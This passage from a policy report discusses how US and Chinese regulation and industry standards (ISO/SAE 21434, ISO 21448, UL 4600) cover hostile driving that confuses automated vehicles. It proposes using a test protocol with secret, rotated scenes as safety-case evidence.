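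- The US had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems in March 2026, according to Sidley. A bill introduced in February, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand NHTSA's authority over such vehicles. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal safety standards have to be specific and objective, so a test with fixed scenes and pass marks might suit US law better than the UN approach.
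- China's mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, focuses on external connections, communications, software updates and data. China has also said that its national regulation on automated driving builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

The main industry standards divide the problem in a way that could leave hostile driving unaddressed. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering for a vehicle's electronic systems and does not prescribe particular technical solutions. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate, which describes a wrong forecast well, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. A company might therefore handle an ordinary driver's confusing movement under ISO 21448 and leave a deliberately confusing one to its security team, which may be looking mainly for tampering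 with computers and messages. UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, is broad enough to include both kinds of movement but does not set pass marks for driving performance.

Regulators might not need a new rule to use the protocol. They could ask for its results as evidence in a safety case, along with the attack model and the detector's false-alarm rate. They would have to keep some test scenes secret and replace them regularly, because manufacturers could tune their software to published scenes.
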